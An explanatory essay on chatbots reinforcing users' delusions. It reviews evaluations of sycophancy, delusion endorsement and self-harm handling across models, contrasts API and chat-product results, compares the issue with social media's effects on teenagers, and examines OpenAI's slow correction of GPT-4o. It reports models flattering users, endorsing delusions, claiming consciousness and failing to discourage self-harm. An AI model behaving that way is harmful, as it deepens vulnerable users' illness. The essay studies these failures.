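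The ranking of the models doesn't depend on any one user. The number of histories per user ranged from 3 to 99, but all the main comparisons by date and size kept the same direction when the researchers left out each user in turn. But the anonymised names sometimes look out of place in a casual chat, which might enable a model to detect that it is being tested.

### What a longer history does

To measure the effect of length, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same histories but started each one up to 400 messages earlier in the conversation. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

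Part of this rise could come from a change in the sample. The researchers could add 350 earlier messages only to histories that had that many, so the 41.1% comes from very long conversations, while the 30.0% comes from all the histories. People in very long conversations may also write about suicide in ways that are harder to recognise. The paper reports results for a fixed set of histories on delusional replies and on discouraging violence, but not on discouraging self-harm. The self-harm histories come from only six users.

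A longer history also contains more bad replies for the model to continue, so the researchers tried to separate the two effects with this equation:

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁ × (extra messages / 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with the behaviour / 0.1) + error

β₁ is the effect of 100 extra messages when the share of bad replies stays the same. It was about 4 percentage points for delusional behaviour and 6 for romantic and other relationship behaviour, and it lowered the discouragement of harm by about 4. Sycophancy did not clearly change. So length seems to weaken the model's caution even when the earlier replies are no worse on average, and a chatbot can become more delusional without becoming more flattering.

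Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found that a longer history can also make some models safer. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 on the ordinary ChatGPT site. By the end, the chatbot had named itself Anima and claimed it was becoming conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality. The researchers then gave five models test messages from Lee, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

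GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave high-risk replies that tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave low-risk replies and intervened more strongly as it grew. When intervening, they often used the relationship with Lee, taking responsibility for what "they" had said earlier so that the change of course would not feel like a betrayal.

This seems to conflict with the result for GPT-5.4, possibly because the extra messages in the two tests contain different information. A single message from Lee gives a model very little information about him, but the 116 turns of history show that he is unwell, and a cautious model can use that. In *DelusionEval*, the basic history already has up to 20 messages from a conversation chosen because it went wrong, so the earlier messages may add little new evidence of illness and a lot of agreement.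 This explanation is a guess, because the two tests also used different models and Nicholls and colleagues used only one conversation.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested models at a pace closer to that of real cases. In late 2025 they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who is lonely and sleepless and gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

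| Model | First reply that raised a mental health problem | Days on which it advised the user to step back from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

A test that stopped after a week would have grouped GPT-4o with the models that never recognised the problem. It would also have missed that GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but kept presenting itself as the user's helper. That may be the wrong kind of support for someone whose delusion involves the chatbot.

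Sterna and colleagues also fault Claude Haiku 4.5 for reacting so early. Many people are tired and stressed and have an odd experience now and then, and a chatbot that tells them all to see a psychiatrist on the third day will annoy most of them. The user's messages followed a fixed script whatever the models replied, so the study can't show whether the early advice would have helped this user or driven him away. Each model also had only one conversation, and another might have gone differently.

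### The chat product and the programming interface

*DelusionEval* and the test by Nicholls and colleagues both used the models' programming interfaces (APIs), through which software sends text directly to a model. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company adds instructions, filters and memory. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half on the ChatGPT site, where research assistants pasted in each message from a simulated user.

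Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as on the site, and it referred users to outside help 40 times less often. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and did slightly worse on the site. It still showed only about a third as much harmful behaviour there as GPT-4o, but it flattered the user nearly once per turn.

The timing of referrals also changed. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and then less and less, whereas GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. Averaged over 20 turns, the two models made referrals at about the same rate. A referral also doesn't prove that a model is keeping track of what the user says is happening. When one simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, GPT-5 kept chatting approvingly.

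The samples were small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Kirgis and colleagues did not report a statistical test of the difference in sycophancy. But a larger audit, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), supports the general finding. It compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine tests, including sycophancy, and found systematic differences between the API and the chat product. Changing the API's settings did not reliably remove them.

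The result for GPT-4o complicates Moore and colleagues' explanation of their rerun. If ChatGPT's instructions made GPT-4o safer, leaving them out of the replay should have raised its score, but the score fell. However, Kirgis and colleagues tested the site in autumn 2025, after OpenAI began adding safeguards, and many of the original conversations probably took place earlier. They also used temporary chats without memory, which could have made the site look safer than it was for regular users.

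They found an even larger difference over time. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour on these prompts. In early October, the model offered under the same version name showed roughly the reverse. The August result is hard to reconcile with the score above 86 that The Decoder reported for GPT-5 that month, unless the two tests used different versions of the model. A published safety score can evidently go out of date within weeks, and users may never learn of the change.

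### Which instructions help

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to improve a model's replies without retraining it. They wrote 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases and simulated each one twice, once in growing distress with a delusion and once in the same distress without it. This control is the study's main strength because it separates the effect of the delusion from that of the distress. Each conversation had 16 turns, and the last four included thoughts of self-harm or harming others.

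GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. Anyone can download and run an open model, so a company can't withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. One of the small models, OLMo-3-7B, directed users in danger to help in 37.2% of turns when they had no delusion, but in only 8.3% when they did. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate users' distress, the models detected at least moderate distress in nearly all of these turns, with or without a delusion.

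Sympathy for the user's feelings does not seem to explain the failure. Runs of sympathetic replies were associated with fewer referrals to help whether or not the conversation involved a delusion, while runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer referrals only when it did.

The researchers then tried several instructions on the four open models:

| Instruction before each reply | Result |
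|---|---|
| Assess the user's distress | Fewer replies that enabled harm, but the benefit disappeared when there was a delusion |
| Assess whether the user has a delusion | No significant fall in delusion confirmation |
| Assess whether the user has a delusion, then write advice on how to reply | Significantly less delusion confirmation |
| Summarise the conversation | Fewer referrals to help and somewhat more delusion confirmation |
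| Follow a fixed safety instruction | More referrals, but no significant fall in delusion confirmation |

The first row shows that assessing distress multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by 0.36 in ordinary conversations but had almost no effect in conversations involving a delusion. A delusion multiplied the effect by 2.69, and 0.36 × 2.69 is about 0.97.

The summaries may have done damage by repeating the delusion to the model just before it replied. A memory feature might do the same, but the study did not test one.

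Even the best instruction depends on the model detecting the delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged as delusional 62% of turns in which the user was only distressed. The models that most needed the instruction were therefore poorly equipped to follow it. The users also reacted to each reply, so conversations under different instructions diverged, and the results reflect both the instruction and the course the conversation took.

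Claude Haiku 4.5 looked almost immune in this simulation but endorsed delusions in 11.9% of its replies in *DelusionEval*. Different judges and definitions may explain some of the gap. But in the simulation the model had replied cautiously from the start, whereas in *DelusionEval*'s replay it continued conversations in which another chatbot had replied enthusiastically. A user who pastes an old conversation into a new chatbot creates much the same situation.

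### What the tests leave out

The newest model in any of these delusion tests is GPT-5.5, from the first half of 2026, so the results do not cover models released since that summer. The reversal in GPT-5's behaviour is a reason not to assume that newer models behave the same or better.

None of the tests reproduces the cross-session memory that a long-term user would have. Sterna and colleagues spread their messages over a month, but one message a day is very little compared with Brooks's ten hours. Moore and colleagues added up to 400 messages, while the longest conversation in their users' logs had more than 5,000. Aquilina and colleagues left out delusions of persecution, the kind Stein-Erik Soelberg reportedly had.

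All of these studies score what the chatbot writes, and none measures what happens to a real user over months. A low rate of bad replies may not be low enough. If GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies, a user who received 500 replies about his theory would get about six endorsements among hundreds of neutral or doubtful answers. He might give up the theory or remember only the six endorsements. A blunt correction could also send him to a more agreeable chatbot. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, but the simulations couldn't show whether a real user would have switched to another chatbot, such as Grok.

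## Is social media's effect on teenagers a good comparison?

Social media is a good comparison for how companies, courts and lawmakers respond to a slow harm, but a poor one for how delusional spirals arise and how researchers can study them. Both kinds of product gained hundreds of millions of users within a few years, both are alleged to cause harm that builds up with use, and the companies behind both counted return visits as success. Good evidence on social media's effects arrived years after most teenagers had joined. Frances and colleagues expect people who sue chatbot makers to borrow from the social media suits, especially the claim that companies hid what they knew about the risks.

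### From Facebook's launch to the first verdicts

Facebook started in 2004, spread from one American college to the next and opened to the general public in 2006. The share of American adults who use social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*.

As early as 2011, the American Academy of Pediatrics warned its members about "Facebook depression" in young people who spend a lot of time on social media. The psychologist Jean Twenge brought the worry to a much larger audience in 2017, when she argued in The Atlantic that smartphones were behind a recent rise in teenage depression.

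In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had these issues, and that for most other problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than hurt. The researchers had asked teenagers what they thought was affecting them, which is weak evidence of cause, but the slide shows that the company had heard about the problem from its own users.

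The first jury verdicts came in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and effects on children's mental health. The penalty was $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal (WXXI News, *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, 2026). In August, a court in the state ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people (Scripps News, *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health*, 2026).

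A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old who said using YouTube and Instagram from an early age had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors deliberated for nine days, were not unanimous and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta argued that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The trial judge has since let the verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

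KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first in which a jury treated social media apps as defective products, but CBS News describes the claims as negligence and failure to warn. The difference matters because OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product does not by itself answer a negligence claim.

Most of the later cases ended before a verdict. Meta settled with nearly all the states in August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial. It denied their allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). Reuters later put the total at up to $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Users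 under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information.

Some tallies of Meta's losses also include a $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October 2026. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that the case concerned data privacy and hate speech, so it is not evidence about teenagers' mental health.

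### What the main studies found

The verdicts did not settle the scientific question of how social media affects teenagers. A civil jury decides whether a product more likely than not harmed one person, while researchers have mostly tried to estimate social media's effect on large groups.

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed three large surveys with 355,358 respondents in total. Surveys like these contain dozens of questions about technology and well-being, so a researcher who tries enough combinations will eventually find an alarming result. Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which meant running all the combinations they considered defensible and looking at the whole range of results. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about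 −0.063.

According to Cosmos' *Teen screen use as harmful as eating potatoes*, the negative association with teenagers' well-being was 4.3 times as strong for bullying as for technology use, and 2.7 times as strong for marijuana use. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that the analysis measured only how long teenagers used technology, so a 12-year-old doing homework on a computer in the afternoon counted the same as one scrolling through social media at 10 p.m. A correlation also can't show whether technology makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more of it.

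Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, got closer to the cause by using the fact that Facebook reached some colleges earlier than others. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels:

effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges still without it)

Suppose that depression rises from 20% to 24% of students at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 20% to 22% at one that hasn't. The estimated effect of Facebook is the difference between the two increases, 2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if depression would have changed by the same amount at both colleges without Facebook. The earliest colleges to get Facebook were unusually selective, but that would distort the result only if their students' mental health was already following a different trend.

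Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health, probably by encouraging unfavourable comparisons with other people. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, puts the increases at 9% for depression and 12% for generalised anxiety disorder. These are relative changes, so if 25 in 100 students had been depressed before, a 9% increase would make it about 27.

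Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known randomised trial, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They randomly chose about 580 of 1,661 American adults, paid them to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and compared them with the rest. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a version with more than 35,000 Facebook or Instagram users before the 2020 election. One group stayed off for six weeks and the other for only the first week.

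| Study | Who was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orben and Przybylski | Adolescents with more and less technology use | At most 0.4% of variation in well-being |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Students at colleges with and without Facebook | Mental health worse by 0.085 standard deviations |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Adults who left Facebook and adults who stayed | Well-being better by 0.09 standard deviations |
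| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Users who left for six weeks and for one | Emotional state better by 0.06 (Facebook) and 0.04 (Instagram) |

All of these effects are small. With a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person who left Facebook would feel better than a randomly chosen person who stayed about 53% of the time. Only the survey analysis concerns teenagers, who are at the centre of the dispute, and it has the weakest design for showing cause.

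### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published its first evaluation, *Early days, early insights*, in July 2026. The evaluation surveyed more than 4,000 families before the ban and about 1,000 of them again three months later, including 803 with children aged 10 to 15.

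The share of these children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and general well-being did not change, and 65.4% of the children said the ban had not affected them. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

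This is a fair test of the ban's early enforcement but not of whether social media harms children. Many children kept watching without an account, so the share using at least one restricted platform fell only from nearly 86% to just over 81%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban*. If each child who stopped had gained a tenth of a standard deviation in well-being, the average for all children would have risen by about 0.005 standard deviations, far too little to detect with 803 children. The season can also distort a before-and-after comparison of the same children. For instance, they reported more homework in the second survey, but the first was around the start of the summer holidays.

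The regulator had earlier reported that platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million under-16 accounts, according to Social Media Today. That figure can suggest much more success than the survey does, because one child can have several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and further surveys will follow the children until late 2027.

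### Why Haidt and Odgers still disagree

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media replaced play and time with friends in the early 2010s, and that this caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression in several countries. He thinks Orben and Przybylski diluted the effect by grouping social media with other screen use. Among girls, he puts the correlation for social media alone at about 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain roughly 2% to 4% of the variation.

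Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a review of the book in Nature that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. When researchers did find a link over time, it was often that teenagers who already had problems later used social media more. A 2015 review that Odgers co-wrote concluded that most of what happens online mirrors life offline, and that the risks are greater for children with existing mental health problems, according to a summary quoted by Boing Boing (2019). She fears that blaming social media will draw attention away from other causes of distress, such as economic hardship.

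More data of the same kind won't necessarily settle this, because Haidt's claim is largely about groups. A girl who quits Instagram while all her friends stay on it may be left out, so a trial that removes individuals could find little benefit even if the whole class would be better off without it. One Australian child told the regulator about feeling left out because friends still had the app, while another felt less pressure now that fewer friends were on it. The college study captured effects on a whole group, but Facebook in 2004 had no "like" button and hardly anyone used it on a phone.

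People can also accept the same estimate and disagree about whether a small effect matters. Orben and Przybylski called the effect they found "too small to warrant policy change", whereas the eSafety Commissioner writes that even small effects can matter across large numbers of children. Haidt thinks waiting for proof is riskier than delaying children's access, while Odgers thinks it is riskier to act on the wrong explanation. Even if the estimate from the colleges is exactly right, it doesn't show how much of the later rise in teenage depression came from social media. Braghieri and colleagues say the ultimate causes of the worsening trends in young people's mental health are still largely unknown.

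### Chatbot harm became visible sooner

A leading economics journal did not publish a study of Facebook's effect on its earliest users until 2022, some 16 years after the college rollout. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and less than three years later, in August 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion. The harm from chatbots probably came to light faster more because it is easier to notice than because oversight was better. A teenager who grows sadder over three years looks like many other teenagers, and her parents can think of plenty of explanations, but a family notices when an accountant decides within a week that the universe is a simulation.

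But recognising individual cases is much easier than measuring an effect on a population, which nobody has done for chatbots. The method that worked for Facebook isn't readily available, because ChatGPT opened to most of the world at once. A company could create a similar comparison by introducing a new memory feature in some regions several months before others and publishing how signs of delusion changed in each.

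Chatbots are easier to study than social media in one respect. A conversation with a chatbot doesn't depend on whether the user's friends use chatbots too, so a trial that assigned individuals rather than whole schools to different versions would capture most of the effect.

### What a transcript adds

In the social media cases, the way the product harms the user is mostly hidden. A platform can record that a girl looked at 200 photographs, but not that one of them made her dislike her face. Kaley told the jury about the emotional "rush" she got from likes and notifications. Her lawyers also had to avoid Section 230, so they based the case on how the apps were designed instead of what she saw there.

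The company's own model produces a chatbot's harmful sentences, and the user's reply comes right after them. Moore and colleagues could therefore count how often a chatbot endorsed a delusion, and Mehta and colleagues could estimate what tended to follow. Nobody could do this with a social media feed where classmates posted the photographs and a girl kept her reaction to herself. The distinction between content and design also mostly disappears with chatbots, because the company's training and instructions shape the text itself.

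Transcripts don't show what would have happened without the chatbot, which is the hardest question to answer. Frances and colleagues compare this problem to the long argument over cannabis and psychosis. For that question, cannabis is arguably a better comparison than Instagram, because the outcome is the same and affects a small minority of users. Unlike cannabis researchers, though, researchers studying chatbots have a record of what the chatbot said at each step.

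### Small averages can hide rare disasters

Haidt and Odgers argue mainly about a modest shift in mood among a large number of teenagers. Delusional spirals are catastrophic but affect very few people, and the statistics researchers use to study social media are poorly suited to detecting them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product lowers the well-being of one user in 1,000 by two standard deviations, enough to take an average person to around the bottom 2%, and leaves everyone else untouched. Even if researchers knew exactly who had been harmed, the share of variation explained would be:

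p(1 − p)d² = 0.001 × 0.999 × 2² ≈ 0.004

Here p is the share of users harmed and d is the size of the harm in standard deviations. The result is 0.4%, the same as Orben and Przybylski's upper figure, even though 800,000 of 800 million users would have been severely harmed. Researchers who knew only how many hours each person had used the product would find a much smaller effect, because most heavy users would be fine.

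A trial that compared averages could also miss a small group of people who were severely harmed. If their harm lowered the average by 0.002 standard deviations, the trial would need nearly 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Orben and Przybylski may not have missed such a group among teenagers, but their result could not rule one out. Likewise, the small average effects in existing chatbot trials do not rule out delusions in a few users. Researchers need to count severe outcomes directly, as drug regulators do with rare side effects.

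The comparison works better for suicidal crises in teenagers. The social media lawsuits include allegations of suicide, and chatbot cases such as Adam Raine's involve similar questions about age and parental oversight. Even so, the comparison is imperfect, because the replies Raine received are on record and there is no comparable record of what teenagers saw over years of scrolling.

### Age limits and changing products

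Nearly all the concessions governments have won from social media companies protect minors. Meta's two-hour limit ends at 18 and Australia's rule at 16. But six of the ten people in the chatbot lawsuits that Frances and colleagues counted by the end of 2025 were adults. Psychotic illnesses most often begin between the late teens and the mid-twenties, so an age limit would stop protecting people just as that risk rises. An age limit also can't work if nobody checks ages, as Australia's first three months showed.

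A social media ban could in theory push children towards chatbots. The evaluation of Australia's ban has so far found no statistically significant change in their chatbot use, although messaging and online games became more popular (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*).

Chatbots also change faster than researchers can study them. The Facebook of the college study barely resembles today's Instagram, but social media's basic features lasted for years. OpenAI revised GPT-4o repeatedly before retiring it. A chatbot study begun on the same day as Australia's two-year evaluation would cover several generations of models by the time the evaluation ended, and its results might not apply to any model still in use. This speed also makes problems easier to fix, because a company can change how a chatbot replies to hundreds of millions of people in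 a day, and teenagers don't have to persuade their friends to leave a platform to benefit.

### Which lessons carry over

Instagram's experience with break reminders applies almost directly to chatbots. NPR reports that lawyers at the states' trial accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting the "Take a Break" feature although very few teenagers used it. OpenAI has added similar reminders to ChatGPT. Unless it publishes how many people stop when they see one, outsiders have little reason to think the reminders protect users. Australia's figure of 4.7 million accounts should be read with the same caution, since a company or regulator can report a lot of activity while the outcome hardly changes.

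Lawsuits can reveal what a company knew, but a settlement can prevent that. Snap settled two days before opening statements in a Los Angeles trial in November 2026, after Meta had settled with the same two plaintiffs. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that such settlements spare executives from testifying and keep internal documents from becoming public. If chatbot makers settle similarly, families may receive money while researchers never see the companies' test results. Less information would be lost if a settlement included an auditor, as Meta's settlement with the states does.

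Age or time limits meant for teenagers on social media would work poorly for chatbots, because many of the people harmed were adults, and two hours of use a day can do an adult a lot of harm.

An argument like the one between Haidt and Odgers may well recur over whether chatbots have made people in general lonelier or more prone to delusions, and it could last as long. Companies don't need to wait for it to end before correcting the faults that transcripts already show, whereas with social media there was seldom a single sentence that anyone could point to and fix. A chatbot's false claim to have broken the world's encryption, for example, is wrong whatever the average effect on users turns out to be.

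## What does the episode show about correcting AI harms after release?

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days. The company took much longer to correct ChatGPT's wider tendency to reinforce delusions, and people died in the meantime. The episode therefore only partly supports OpenAI's argument that releasing AI in steps makes it safer.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

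OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* sets out the main argument for iterative deployment. The company hopes to build AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, and thinks a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it lets people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". It also lets developers learn through a "tight feedback loop" instead of having only one chance to get it right. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that society must have time to adjust. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the boldest claim, that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

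According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised that last post in March 2025, arguing that it tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The following month OpenAI released HH, the flattering update, although some testers thought it felt off. Their doubts fell far short of incontrovertible evidence, so the decision fits his description. A week later, OpenAI promised to block future launches if testers raised such doubts, even when A/B tests look good.

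For gradual release to work as OpenAI describes, somebody has to notice the harm, and the developer has to trace it to something it can change. The developer then has to make the change before the harm spreads much further, and the people already harmed have to be able to recover. HH and the wider pattern of delusional spirals score very differently on these four conditions:

| Condition | HH, the April 2025 update | Delusional spirals |
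|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | Yes, within a weekend | Yes, but mostly outsiders, over several months |
| The developer finds the cause | Largely, within about a week | In part |
| The correction outpaces the harm | Yes, OpenAI removed HH within five days | No |
| People can recover | Unknown | Some did, others died |

### Who noticed, and what OpenAI traced

Relatives, reporters and users found much of the harm from delusional spirals. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a blog post from May 2025, already linked press reports of delusions to ChatGPT's flattery, and its author wanted to know how often this happened. OpenAI published its first estimate more than five months later.

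The fact that outsiders noticed the problem first does not by itself count against iterative deployment. OpenAI never claimed that it would find every problem alone, and part of its argument is that people and institutions learn by using AI. But outsiders' reports have to reach someone who can act on them, and Allan Brooks's did not.

OpenAI quickly traced HH's flattery to its training. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Delusional spirals are harder to trace because long conversations, memory and the user's own condition may all contribute. In its posts about April, OpenAI explained only HH's flattery, although the version that replaced HH was sycophantic too.

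OpenAI did not need a complete explanation to act, however. It could try to stop ChatGPT from calling an amateur's theory a historic discovery without knowing how many people such praise had made ill.

### Growth pulled the other way

In late April 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By October it had 800 million. If the rate of harm per user had stayed the same, the number of people harmed each week would have risen by 60% while OpenAI worked on a correction.

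The correction also hurt OpenAI commercially. In October, when OpenAI published the results of its retraining, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could act more like a friend again. Customers could soon choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

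Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since 2001, had described the incentive in June. He said that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user" (The New York Times, reproduced in Longreads, 2025).

But when OpenAI announced GPT-5, it reported reducing sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on messages designed to provoke flattery, while acknowledging that such reductions can make users less satisfied. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the announcement in their online essay *AI-Induced Psychosis*, which is unrelated to Hua's study of almost the same name. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers in August, days after removing it, which is the clearest sign that user demand delayed the correction.

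### Low stakes for whom?

Some people recover from a spiral, but recovery can take much longer than a company takes to change its software. In *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, Bond (2026) reports on Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter who had started using ChatGPT to outline screenplays during her master's degree. Her conversations changed in the spring of 2025, and she spent two months in what NPR calls an "AI rabbit hole". In February 2026, she was still recovering. Ms. A, a patient Pierre and colleagues describe, recovered fully from her delusions in a week but relapsed three months later.

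In its posts, OpenAI discusses the stakes mainly for society as a whole, and it lists risks ranging from harm to one person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". On that scale the stakes in 2025 were low, because delusional spirals did not prevent anyone from correcting later models, but they were extremely high for the families of people who died.

Anyone who accepts some harm now to avoid greater harm later also has to consider who bears it. People in a drug trial know they are in one and are told the known risks. OpenAI's website had a small notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but users would not have learned from it that the product might support a delusion for weeks.

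### How long was the correction lag?

The correction lag runs from the acknowledgement of a harm to a change shown to reduce it. OpenAI admitted GPT-4o's failings in early August 2025, but its leaders had received the strange emails in March. The table gives approximate times from both points:

| End point | Weeks from the start of August 2025 | Weeks from mid-March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default (August 7, 2025) | 1 | 21 |
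| OpenAI publishes the results of its retraining (October 27, 2025) | 12 | 32 |
| GPT-4o leaves the consumer app (February 13, 2026) | 28 | 48 |
| Fewer users become deluded | Not shown | Not shown |

October is the best end date for the problem with ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's August figures showed less flattery but did not measure delusions, and the August API version of GPT-5 did badly in a test by Kirgis and colleagues.

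By October, outside groups had also tested GPT-5. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. An MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

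The August change probably reduced the number of people exposed to GPT-4o much more than the February retirement did. As a rough illustration, 500 million people using it for 20 weeks is 10 billion weeks of use. If 0.1% of 800 million people then kept using it for the remaining 27 weeks, they would add about 22 million weeks, or 0.2% as much. Not everybody used the default model, and more than 0.1% may have kept GPT-4o at first, but the difference would still be large. The people who kept it may also have been at greater risk than the average user, so retiring the model could matter more than their small share of total use would suggest.

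### New models arrived faster than the correction

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of models' capabilities. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's October results came 12 weeks after its admission, almost twice that median, and 32 weeks after the emails, between four and five times the median. GPT-4o's retirement came 28 weeks after the admission, four times the median.

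The actual releases show a similar pattern. By Epoch's scores, the top model changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, then Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

When a correction arrives several models late, not every model in between necessarily had the same fault. Sycophancy is distinct from capability, and GPT-4o, the model behind most of the reported spirals, was far from the most capable. Epoch AI scores its November 2024 version at about 129 and o1, released the following month, at about 143. The number of people who used GPT-4o, and how long they used it, mattered more than its rank.

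The seven-week figure can also exaggerate progress, because Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the jumps between leading models have shrunk.

The delay weakens OpenAI's claim that it learns from the current system how to make the next one safe. When a lesson takes 32 weeks to learn, developers release several more systems without it in the meantime. OpenAI could still apply this lesson to later versions of ChatGPT. A similar delay would be more serious if a harm grew with capability. Epoch estimates that the top score on its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. That is nearly 9 points in 32 weeks, more than the gap between o1 and GPT-5, though index points measure performance on tests and don't translate directly into danger.

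Outside testing has also fallen behind new models. The newest model in the published delusion tests is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. By November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed reports on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then the top two models on its index.

### Gradual in power, but not in audience

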